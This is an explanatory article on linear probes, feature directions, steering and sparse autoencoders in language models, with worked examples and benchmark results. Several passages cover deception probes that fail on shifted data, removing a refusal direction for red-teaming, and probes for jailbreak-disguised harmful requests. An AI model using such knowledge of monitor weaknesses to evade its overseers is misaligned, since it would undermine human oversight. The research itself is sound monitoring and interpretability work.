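# Linear Probes and Feature Directions: Can They Support Stress Testing and Dataset Construction?

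## What activations, directions and probes are

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it runs, and returns a score for some property, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. A feature direction is a line through the space of those activations that researchers take to represent one such property, or concept. Fitting a linear probe produces a direction, and any direction can serve as a probe with an added threshold. Researchers use probes and directions to monitor language models for deception and to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Stress testing and dataset construction are more demanding uses because both depend on whether the direction tracks the concept it is named after.

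### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result on. The list of numbers at a given layer, for a given input, is called an activation. Each new input produces new activations, while the network's weights stay fixed once training has set them.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation after that as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This vector is called the residual stream,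 and each token position has its own. The paper describes layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, but in the rest of the literature on probes, and below, those words describe what the researcher does.

Residual streams are large. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), for example, tests probes on four sizes of Google DeepMind's Gemma 3. The smallest of these has 1 billion parameters, 26 layers and 1,152 numbers per activation. The largest has 27 billion parameters, 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per activation, so a text of 100 tokens produces 6,200 activations, or about 33 million numbers.

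Nobody probes all of a model's activations at once, so every result depends on the choice of layer and token position. Kumar uses the last token of the model's response, reasoning that the model has by then fully committed to an honest or a deceptive answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for early signs that a model will call an external tool. It fits a separate probe for each combination of sampled layer and token position, using nine positions, the first of which comes before the model has produced any reasoning.

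Researchers look for directions rather than single entries of the vector because a concept is more likely to show up as a mixture of many entries, and a direction specifies the proportions of that mixture. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that act on it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for any single entry to mean anything on its own.

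### Projecting an activation onto a direction

An activation with two entries can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. An activation with 5,376 entries is a point in a space nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is an arrow from the origin, and projecting an activation onto it means measuring how far along the arrow the point lies. If the arrow has length 1, we calculate this distance by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

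For example, an activation might be (3, 1) and a direction (0.6, 0.8). The direction has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the activation's projection onto it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the direction represents falsehood, 2.6 measures how strongly the activation represents falsehood.

A quite different activation, (1, 2.5), also has a projection of 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6. A projection keeps one number and discards everything at right angles to the arrow, which in the large Gemma model is 5,375 of the 5,376 dimensions. This is useful if topic, length and tone lie entirely in the discarded dimensions and the arrow represents only the concept. But if tone lies even partly along the arrow, changing the tone will also change the projection.

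### Linear probes

A linear probe adds a constant to this calculation. For an activation h, its score is

score = w · h + b,

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of the activation, and b is a single number. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2, the activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 and the activation (1, 0.5) scores −1. Logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe, then squeezes the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which gives about 0.65 and 0.27 here. The points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary between "yes" and "no". The vector w stands at right angles to that boundary, and when people talk about the direction of a probe they mean w.

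To fit a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, saves the activations, and lets an optimiser adjust w and b until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as they can. The network itself stays untouched. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. (Logistic regression is not the only way to get a direction; subtracting one average activation from another is a popular shortcut.)

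Alain and Bengio also worried about overfitting, which is a risk with language models too. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model has 5,376 weights. Kumar trains on 1,200 examples, 60% of a set of 2,000. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good fit to the training examples therefore means very little, so researchers limit the size of the weights during fitting and report results on held-out examples.

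### AUROC

The usual measure of those results is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

Suppose a deception probe scores five responses. Three are deceptive, with scores of 2.1, 0.9 and −0.2. Two are honest, with scores of 0.4 and −1.3. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a deceptive response with an honest one:

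- 2.1 beats both 0.4 and −1.3: two pairs in the right order.
- 0.9 beats both as well: two more.
- −0.2 beats −1.3 but loses to 0.4: one right, one wrong.

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. Flipping the sign of every score would change the AUROC to 1/6.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all five would leave it at 0.83, but a monitor that raises an alarm at any score above zero would then flag every response. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the positives are. If 10 responses in 10,000 are deceptive, a threshold that catches 90% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will catch 9 deceptive responses and raise about 500 false alarms.

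### Where the idea came from

The idea that meaning might lie along directions became prominent with word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for each word. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands very close to "queen", and that the step from a singular noun to its plural is roughly the same for different nouns. Their best vectors got almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies right, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Later results were mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one. In 2016 Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to the intermediate layers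 of image classifiers. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without reversal from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the deepest layer they probed, even though training directly pushes only the final layer towards linear separability. The name "linear representation hypothesis", for the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space, spread much later. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They add that a substantial fraction of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify its methods and doesn't test it.

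### Reading and writing

A probe computes a score from an activation without changing the model's computation. Steering changes the activation while the model runs, so every later layer computes from the changed version, but the weights stay the same. In the simplest form, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes, steering replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is the direction and the number α sets the strength of the change.

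In the example above, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), and the projection rises from 2.6 to 4.6. To remove the direction from the original activation, a researcher subtracts the projection times the direction, 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (1.44, −1.08), whose projection is zero.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) made "reading" and "control" the two halves of a research programme, and many studies now do both. *Therefore I am. I Think*, for instance, adds a vector to the activations to encourage tool calls and subtracts it to suppress them. But success at reading doesn't guarantee success at control. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the claim that a feature can be decoded from a layer and the claim that the model uses it to produce its output. A probe supports only the first claim. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models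 that take images as well as text, explains that it uses steering because probes often find features that play no causal part in the model's behaviour. It tests for a causal role by showing the model a picture of one thing, steering towards another, and checking whether the caption changes.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studies language models that get medical questions wrong. The activations contained a weak but statistically reliable signal of these failures, but steering with that signal did not correct them. This held whether the added vector came from contrasting examples or from a probe's weights, and whether it was added at one, three or five layers. The added vectors were fairly large, at about 17% of the length of the residual stream vector in the layers where the signal was clearest. The paper doesn't claim to have tried every kind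 of intervention, so others might still work.

Geometry also explains why a good reading vector can be a poor writing vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature, which activations contain in varying amounts, from the vector that best measures that amount. Its example features are "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model represents cat along (1, 0) and happy along (0.6, 0.8). A text with 2 units of cat and 1 of happy then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the cat vector gives 2.6, which is too high because happy contributes 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to happy and returns exactly 2.

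So (1, −0.75) is the better direction for reading "cat" from an activation. But adding it to an activation increases "cat" by about 1.56 units and decreases "happy" by about 0.94. To increase only "cat", one has to add (1, 0).

### Two jobs, each with two meanings

A stress test puts a system under conditions chosen to make it fail if it has a hidden weakness. When the test involves directions, that system may be the model or the probe.

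A researcher can test a model by steering it, for example by removing a direction that seems to represent refusing harmful requests, and watching for bad behaviour that ordinary prompts did not bring out. Zou and colleagues mention early uses of this kind in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The test relies on writing to the model's activations, so it needs a direction that changes what the researcher intends to change and little else.

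A researcher can test a probe by changing the model's inputs, without editing its activations. Kumar trained a probe on answers that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave under instructions to be honest or to lie. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 on held-out examples of the same kind, but 0.147 on a different dataset, where the model's answers contradicted its own apparent beliefs. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on that dataset, and the same probe with its sign reversed would score 0.853.

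"Dataset construction" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean using a direction to filter training data, by scoring each candidate example on its projection onto the direction and keeping or discarding it accordingly. This requires only reading activations, but any error in the direction carries over into the data and may then affect the trained model.

A dataset may also be used to train a probe, in which case the researcher has to decide what the examples should have in common and what should vary. When Kumar tested deception probes on responses in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, the probes for the largest model fell to chance. Adding four styles to the training examples, with the same model and type of probe, raised the average AUROC on four other styles to 0.983. The models in all these tests had been instructed to deceive, though, and Kumar leaves open whether the results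 carry over to a model that deceives for its own reasons.

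## How directions are found

All the methods below start from saved activations, usually one per text. Some also need a label for every text, some need matched pairs of texts, and a few need neither. The methods make different assumptions about how the model stores the concept, so they can return different directions from the same activations. In the formulas, h is an activation, y is its label (1 if the text has the concept, 0 if it doesn't), and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the texts with and without the concept.

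### Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights

Logistic regression turns the score w · h + b into a probability p. Fitting it means choosing w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of texts. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term is the penalty: the squares of all the weights, added up and multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, an optimiser without a penalty can keep lowering the first term for ever by making the weights larger.

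Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried ten values for each probe. Another version of the penalty, called L1, adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

The penalty affects the direction of w as well as its length. When λ is very large, the weights are tiny and every predicted probability stays close to the base rate. w then points along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the two averages. With a smaller λ, the direction also depends on how the entries of the activation vary together.

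Logistic regression needs labelled examples with and without the concept, but they don't have to be paired. It assumes that a flat boundary separates the two groups. The researcher also assumes that the groups differ in the concept itself, rather than in something correlated with it.

### Difference in means

A simpler method skips the optimiser and takes

d = μ₁ − μ₀.

This method also needs labels, but it doesn't need pairs. It assumes that other differences between texts with the concept and texts without it average out, so that both groups are, for example, equally long, angry and formal on average.

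In the earlier example, cat is stored along (1, 0), happy is stored along (0.6, 0.8), and the probe for reading cat is (1, −0.75). Suppose a researcher collects texts with and without cats, where the cat texts have one more unit of cat and happiness varies equally in both groups. The difference in means is then (1, 0), so this method finds the writing vector for cat, not the reading vector.

To get the reading direction from the same data, one multiplies by the inverse of the within-class covariance:

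w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here Σ is a matrix that records how each pair of entries varies together among texts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1936. Suppose happiness has a variance of 1 and random noise adds a variance of 0.01 in every direction. Then Σ has rows (0.37, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.65), and the corrected direction is proportional to (0.65, −0.48), or (1, −0.74), which is almost identical to the probe above.

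Raising the noise variance to 1 changes the result of the same calculation to (1, −0.29). The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it amplifies noise by a quarter, and when there is a lot of noise it is better to leave some of the happiness in the reading. The best direction for reading a concept therefore depends on the texts as well as the model.

The correction can also repair some imbalances. If the cat texts are half a unit happier on average, the difference in means becomes (1.3, 0.4), which mixes the two concepts. In the low-noise case, the corrected direction is still about (1, −0.73). This works only because happiness varies within the groups. If every cat text were equally happy and every other text equally sad, no formula could separate the two concepts.

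In a real model, Σ is hard to estimate. For an activation with 5,376 entries, it contains over 14 million distinct numbers, and if there are fewer texts than entries, the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal. A large constant pulls the direction towards the plain difference in means, much as a heavy penalty does in logistic regression. Unpenalised linear regression on the 0/1 labels gives the same direction as the covariance correction, and logistic regression approaches it when the two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance.

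### What separates a reading vector from a writing vector

Garg and colleagues give the general rule behind the example. Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each stored along its own vector aⱼ in an amount zⱼ. A probe bᵢ for feature i then returns

zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ).

For this to equal zᵢ, the product bᵢ · aᵢ has to be 1 and every other product has to be close to 0. The probe must therefore be nearly at right angles to the vectors that store other features, but those vectors may point in similar directions. In the example, the probe for happy is (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to cat. The activation (2.6, 0.8) is made up of 2 units of cat and 1 of happy, and the probe returns exactly 1 for it.

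The angle between the probe for cat and the vector that stores it is about 37 degrees. Garg and colleagues prove that in a large enough space, a probe can read a feature accurately even when the two vectors are almost perpendicular, but this requires long vectors. If all the probes and storage vectors have a length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must be nearly identical to the vector that stores its feature.

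Some researchers alter their directions after fitting them. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fit linear classifiers for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then apply the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which removes from each direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones. The result depends on the order of the directions. Starting with cat keeps cat at (1, 0) and turns happy into (0, 0.8), while starting with happy turns cat into (0.64, −0.48), a shorter version of cat's probe. Palit and colleagues find that their four directions are nearly orthogonal after the procedure and treat this as a property of the model. This is weak evidence, because Gram–Schmidt makes any set of directions orthogonal.

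### Principal components of paired differences

Zou and colleagues, in their work on representation engineering, used pairs of inputs. A pair might consist of the same statement preceded by an instruction to be honest and by an instruction to be dishonest. The steps are:

1. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair, which gives a difference δᵢ.
2. Find the vector d of length 1 that maximises Σ (d · δᵢ)². This is the first principal component, the line along which the differences are largest overall.
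3. Choose which way the line points.

A principal component has no natural sign, so the last step needs at least a few labels to set it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) calculates the correlation between the projections and the labels and flips the vector if the correlation is negative. The second step can also go wrong, because standard software subtracts the average difference before looking for components. If every difference runs from dishonest to honest, that average is the direction being sought, and subtracting it removes it. Randomising the order within each pair avoids this.

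The method assumes that the concept accounts for most of the variation among the differences. Suppose the pairs differ by 1 unit of cat, but also by 2 units of happiness, up in half the pairs and down in the other half. The differences are then (2.2, 1.6) and (−0.2, −1.6). Their average is (1, 0), so the difference in means still finds cat. The first principal component is about (0.70, 0.72), which is about 7 degrees from happy. It lies close to happy because happiness varies more than cat across the differences, even though happiness doesn't predict which member of a pair has the cat.

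### A single contrast pair

With one pair of texts there is nothing to average:

d = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻).

Turner and colleagues used this for steering in 2023, with pairs as short as "Love" and "Hate". It needs almost no data and only two runs of the model, but it assumes that the two texts differ in the concept and in nothing else that the model represents. If a cat text also happens to be half a unit happier than its partner, the result is (1.3, 0.4), and there are no other pairs to average out the error. Averaging over 100 pairs makes such errors about ten times smaller if they are independent. Adding more pairs doesn't remove a consistent difference, such as the positive text always being longer.

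### Directions without labels

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in 2022 as a way to find a direction for truth without telling the method which statements are true. The researcher takes questions with two possible answers and writes out both, so that each question gives one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". Exactly one of the two is correct. Next, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No", because otherwise the easiest thing to detect would be the last word. An optimiser then fits a probe that gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two texts and minimises the average of

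(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors having one probability close to 0. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so a low loss doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or falsehood. A probe could also reach a low loss by tracking any other property that exactly one of the two answers has. For example, if each prompt mentions what some character believes, a probe that tracks agreement with that character would do just as well. The method therefore relies on truth being the easiest such property to find in the activations.

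The model's own vocabulary is another source of directions. A language model holds a vector for every token it can produce, and it scores each candidate for the next token by projecting the final activation onto that token's vector. The logit lens, an older interpretability method, applies the same vectors to earlier layers. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas et al., 2024) compares several methods and notes that the logit lens is the only one of them that needs no training data. In the paper's tests on four models, it also steered the output towards simple, concrete topics better than probes and sparse autoencoders did. However, the method needs a token that represents the topic, as "Paris" does, so it is not much help for a concept like deception.

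### Recursive feature machines

All the supervised methods so far assume that the concept varies along a straight line through activation space. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly fits a nonlinear predictor and then finds the directions that most affect its predictions. *Science* published a later version in February 2026.

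In the first step, it predicts the label of an activation from the labels of nearby training examples. It measures nearness with

K(x, z) = exp( −(1/L) √( (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z) ) ),

where L sets how quickly influence falls off with distance and M is a matrix that determines how much each direction counts. At the start M is the identity, so all directions count equally. The predictor is f(z) = Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ), with the numbers αᵢ chosen to fit the training labels.

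In the second step, the method calculates the gradient of f at each training example, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest. It then replaces M with the average of these gradients multiplied by their own transposes:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

In the next round, distance along the influential directions counts for more. After several rounds, the researcher takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which the predictor was most sensitive on average, and sets its sign by correlation with the labels. The method can add something only if the predictor is nonlinear, because a linear predictor has the same gradient w everywhere, so M would be wwᵀ and its top eigenvector would be w again.

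Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept. The prompts don't need to be paired, and the labels can be graded, like the star ratings of product reviews used in one experiment. If a concept occupies several dimensions, one can also use further eigenvectors of M.

They compared these directions with others on several benchmarks, which cover harmful requests to agents (AgentHarm), toxic chat messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The table gives F1 scores for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. F1 combines the share of positives a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. "Representation reading" is the method of Zou and colleagues.

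| Method, best single layer | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| Linear regression | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Logistic regression | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| Representation reading | 0.667 | 0.160 | 0.850 |

The recursive feature machine does best on one benchmark but scores below plain linear regression on the other two, though only narrowly on TruthGen. F1 also depends on the chosen threshold, so some of these gaps may come from the threshold rather than the direction. In a hallucination test, for example, logistic regression had the best single-layer accuracy on question answering, at 92.8%. On more general text, the same kind of probe had an accuracy of 71.0% but an F1 of only 0.244, which suggests that it rarely flagged any text as hallucinated. The recursive feature machine had an accuracy of 82.0% and an F1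 of 0.669.

Beaglehole and colleagues also used the directions for steering, and the results don't fit the cat and happy example very well. The difference in means is the better writing vector in that example, but when they steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, recursive feature machines did best, and linear and logistic regression also beat the difference in means. Principal components produced no valid translation. On translation between human languages, all five methods did about equally well. Possible reasons for the mismatch are that real prompts don't balance the other features as neatly as the example does, and that the model doesn't store "JavaScript" along one line. Beaglehole and colleagues call it surprising that directions found by classification work for steering at all, and leave the reason open.

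### Layer, token position and pooling

Each of these methods gives a separate direction for each layer. Palit and colleagues measured the average score of texts with a given concept at each layer of a model and noted where it made its largest jump. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness. A model has done very little processing of the text by layer 1, so it seems unlikely that the jump there marks where the model computes whether a text is true. A score can also rise because activations get longer from layer to layer, even if they don't align more closely with the direction.

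Most researchers try several layers and keep the best. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of the 42 layers in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also chose layer 20, for a different task and the chat version of the same model.

Beaglehole and colleagues combine all the layers instead. They project the activation at each layer onto that layer's direction and train a second predictor on the resulting numbers. For logistic regression, this raised accuracy on the general hallucination test from 71.0% to 81.8%. Combining layers doesn't always help. On AgentHarm, the recursive feature machine's F1 fell from 0.814 to 0.689 when the second predictor was also a recursive feature machine, and was almost unchanged, at 0.815, when it was linear regression.

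The token position matters because each activation in a left-to-right transformer can reflect only the text up to that token. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues probe there. When Smith and colleagues looked for harmful intent in users' messages, the marker that closes the user's turn was a good position. They suggest that information about the request collects at that token. The best position may be different for a property of the model's answer, because the model has not generated the answer at that point.

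Instead of choosing one position, we can pool, or combine, results from many tokens. Suppose a probe gives one token of a 100-token text a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. The average score is 0.03, the maximum is 3, and the score at the last token is probably 0. Averaging suits properties that run through a whole text, such as its language. Taking the maximum can catch a single incriminating phrase, but a longer text is more likely to produce a stray high score.

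Taking the maximum of the scores is different from taking the maximum of each entry of the activations before fitting a probe. Two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3) would give (3, 3), which is not the activation of any token. Since individual entries have no special meaning, the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works poorly. They did better with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

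score = Σₜ sₜ (xₜ · v), where sₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σᵤ exp(xᵤ · q).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is the direction used to score each token for the concept, and q is a second direction that determines how much weight each token gets. The weights sₜ are positive and add up to 1. If q is zero, the result is the average score across tokens. When q gives one token nearly all the weight, the result is close to that token's score.

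### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions at once, with no labels and no particular concept in mind. It is a small network that takes in an activation x and tries to rebuild it from a short list of ingredients. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out, it calculates

z = ReLU( TopK( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc ) ),
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

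The vector z usually has many more entries than x. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise ‖x̂ − x‖², the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. An older version leaves out TopK and adds λ Σ|zᵢ| to this loss, which also pushes most entries to zero.

Each entry of z, called a latent, has two directions. A row of W_enc determines how to read the latent from the activation, and a column of W_dec is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. People have disagreed about which is the feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues consider both to be true directions, since one reads the feature and the other writes it.

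This method requires a large set of unlabelled activations. It relies on the assumption that any one piece of text involves few concepts, even though language as a whole involves many. Training does not label the latents, so researchers usually show another language model the texts on which a latent has a high value and ask it what those texts have in common.

If the latents were the model's own concepts, they should work well as inputs to a probe. A probe limited to a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression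 on them. They compared the results with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression.

Their procedure simulates a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then evaluates it on test data. They ran it once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC would be slightly lower than without those probes. Including them didn't meaningfully improve results with little data or very unequal groups either. They also compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression after randomly flipping up to half the training labels, and again found no advantage.

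On eight datasets, the kind of text also changed between training and testing, and ordinary logistic regression generally held up better. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages. The latent's automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this limitation.

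Smith and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent didn't fit even the training set well. A combination of about 20 latents did, but it performed noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. The gap was partly due to information that the autoencoder discards. A linear probe lost about 0.05 of AUROC on the new data when trained on reconstructions instead of the original activations.

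After these results, the DeepMind team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They left two explanations open. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no latent for it, or the concept may exist and the autoencoder may have missed it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation, at least in general, with a test on artificial data whose features were known in advance. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured around 71% of the variation in the data. So a good reconstruction doesn't mean that the autoencoder has found the right directions.

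One earlier study found a small advantage for autoencoder probes when it pooled the latents over all tokens and, for comparison, pooled the activations entry by entry. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. Pooling raised the share on which autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6% when the baseline probes used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once they added the probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared when they looked hard enough for a strong baseline.

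Peng and colleagues accept these results but think they apply more narrowly than people assume. In each test, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect labelled examples of it. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so it isn't surprising that a probe on the original does better. They see autoencoders as useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. A researcher can look for latents that predict whether readers click on a headline, or that are active when a model does addition, and then work out what those latents represent. A supervised probe can't do this, because someone has to name the concept before fitting the probe.

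The negative studies themselves offer some support for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations did not match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. The latent classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than a logistic regression trained on the dataset, presumably because it was not trained on the faulty labels.

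In another dataset, a latent for punctuation often distinguished AI-written texts from human ones because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw without an autoencoder by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. But they first needed a labelled dataset and a probe, and a probe gives one direction, while an autoencoder gives a list of separate directions to inspect.

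Smith and colleagues used linear probes and an autoencoder together. While preparing their data, they noticed that one of the autoencoder latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests simply detected question marks, because all the questions were in the harmless set. They cleaned up such differences before training any of the probes in the comparison. The linear probe outperformed the autoencoder, but its near-perfect score was partly due to this cleanup, which the autoencoder had helped with.

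## Three views of what a direction is

The same activations can yield several different directions for one concept. Whether one of these is correct depends on what a direction is, and interpretability researchers disagree about that. Some think that directions are the units in which the model stores and combines information, so there is a right answer to find (the units view). Others treat a direction as an instrument and judge it by how well it does a job (the instrument view). Still others suspect that a direction reflects the analyst's data more than anything the model computes (the data view). Many people mix these views. Someone might accept the units view for the concept "French", for example, but not for "deception".

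### The units view

The best-known statement of the units view comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They claim that an activation can be described as a combination of features that each make sense on their own, and that each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of the kind introduced earlier, with each feature stored in some amount along its own vector. Only this sum has to be linear. The model may need many layers of non-linear computation to work out whether a text is sarcastic, but it then stores the answer as an amount along one direction.

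Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to store features as directions. First, a network's basic operation is to multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. The total is larger the better the input matches the weights, so this operation naturally produces an amount along a direction. Second, the next layer also begins with weighted sums, so it can read a feature that lies along a direction in one step, while non-linear storage would take several layers to decode. Third, directions help with generalisation. If "French" has the same direction in news articles and in recipes, what the model learns about French from the articles carries over to the recipes. Elhage and colleagues don't rule out non-linear storage, but they suspect it is generally inefficient.

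A feature is harder to define. Counting any function of the input would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", while counting only concepts that people understand would exclude a chemical property that a protein-folding model has learned but nobody has named. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any model represents it. Neither definition guarantees that a given model uses "deception" or "harmfulness" as a feature, and the model may have directions that match no concept the analyst cares about.

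Saurez, Lee and Har argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) that the architecture of transformers makes directions inevitable. Some parts of a transformer, including the final step that scores candidates for the next token, pass information on through purely linear maps. If such a map picks up a feature from an activation h, it computes w · h with the same vector w in every context. Two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to w give the same result, so whatever the map picks up about the feature lies along w.

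A small transformer trained on division modulo 97, with a non-linear network in place of the linear final step, reached about 95% accuracy. A linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the linear structure appeared anyway, so a non-linear final step allows non-linear arrangements but does not require them.

The argument covers only features that a linear map can read, and it doesn't show that any particular concept is one of them. Most layers of a transformer also contain non-linear steps, which can combine several linear readings into something no single direction captures. The vector w is a direction for reading a concept, but Saurez and colleagues go on to claim that the activation for the word "France" points along the direction of the concept France, which is a claim about how the model writes the concept. The reading and writing directions can differ,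 and in the earlier example those for "cat" were 37 degrees apart.

### Room for more features than dimensions

An activation with 5,376 entries has room for only 5,376 mutually perpendicular directions, and language surely involves more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that models use superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But each feature that is present slightly raises or lowers the readings of others. This interference matters less when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given text.

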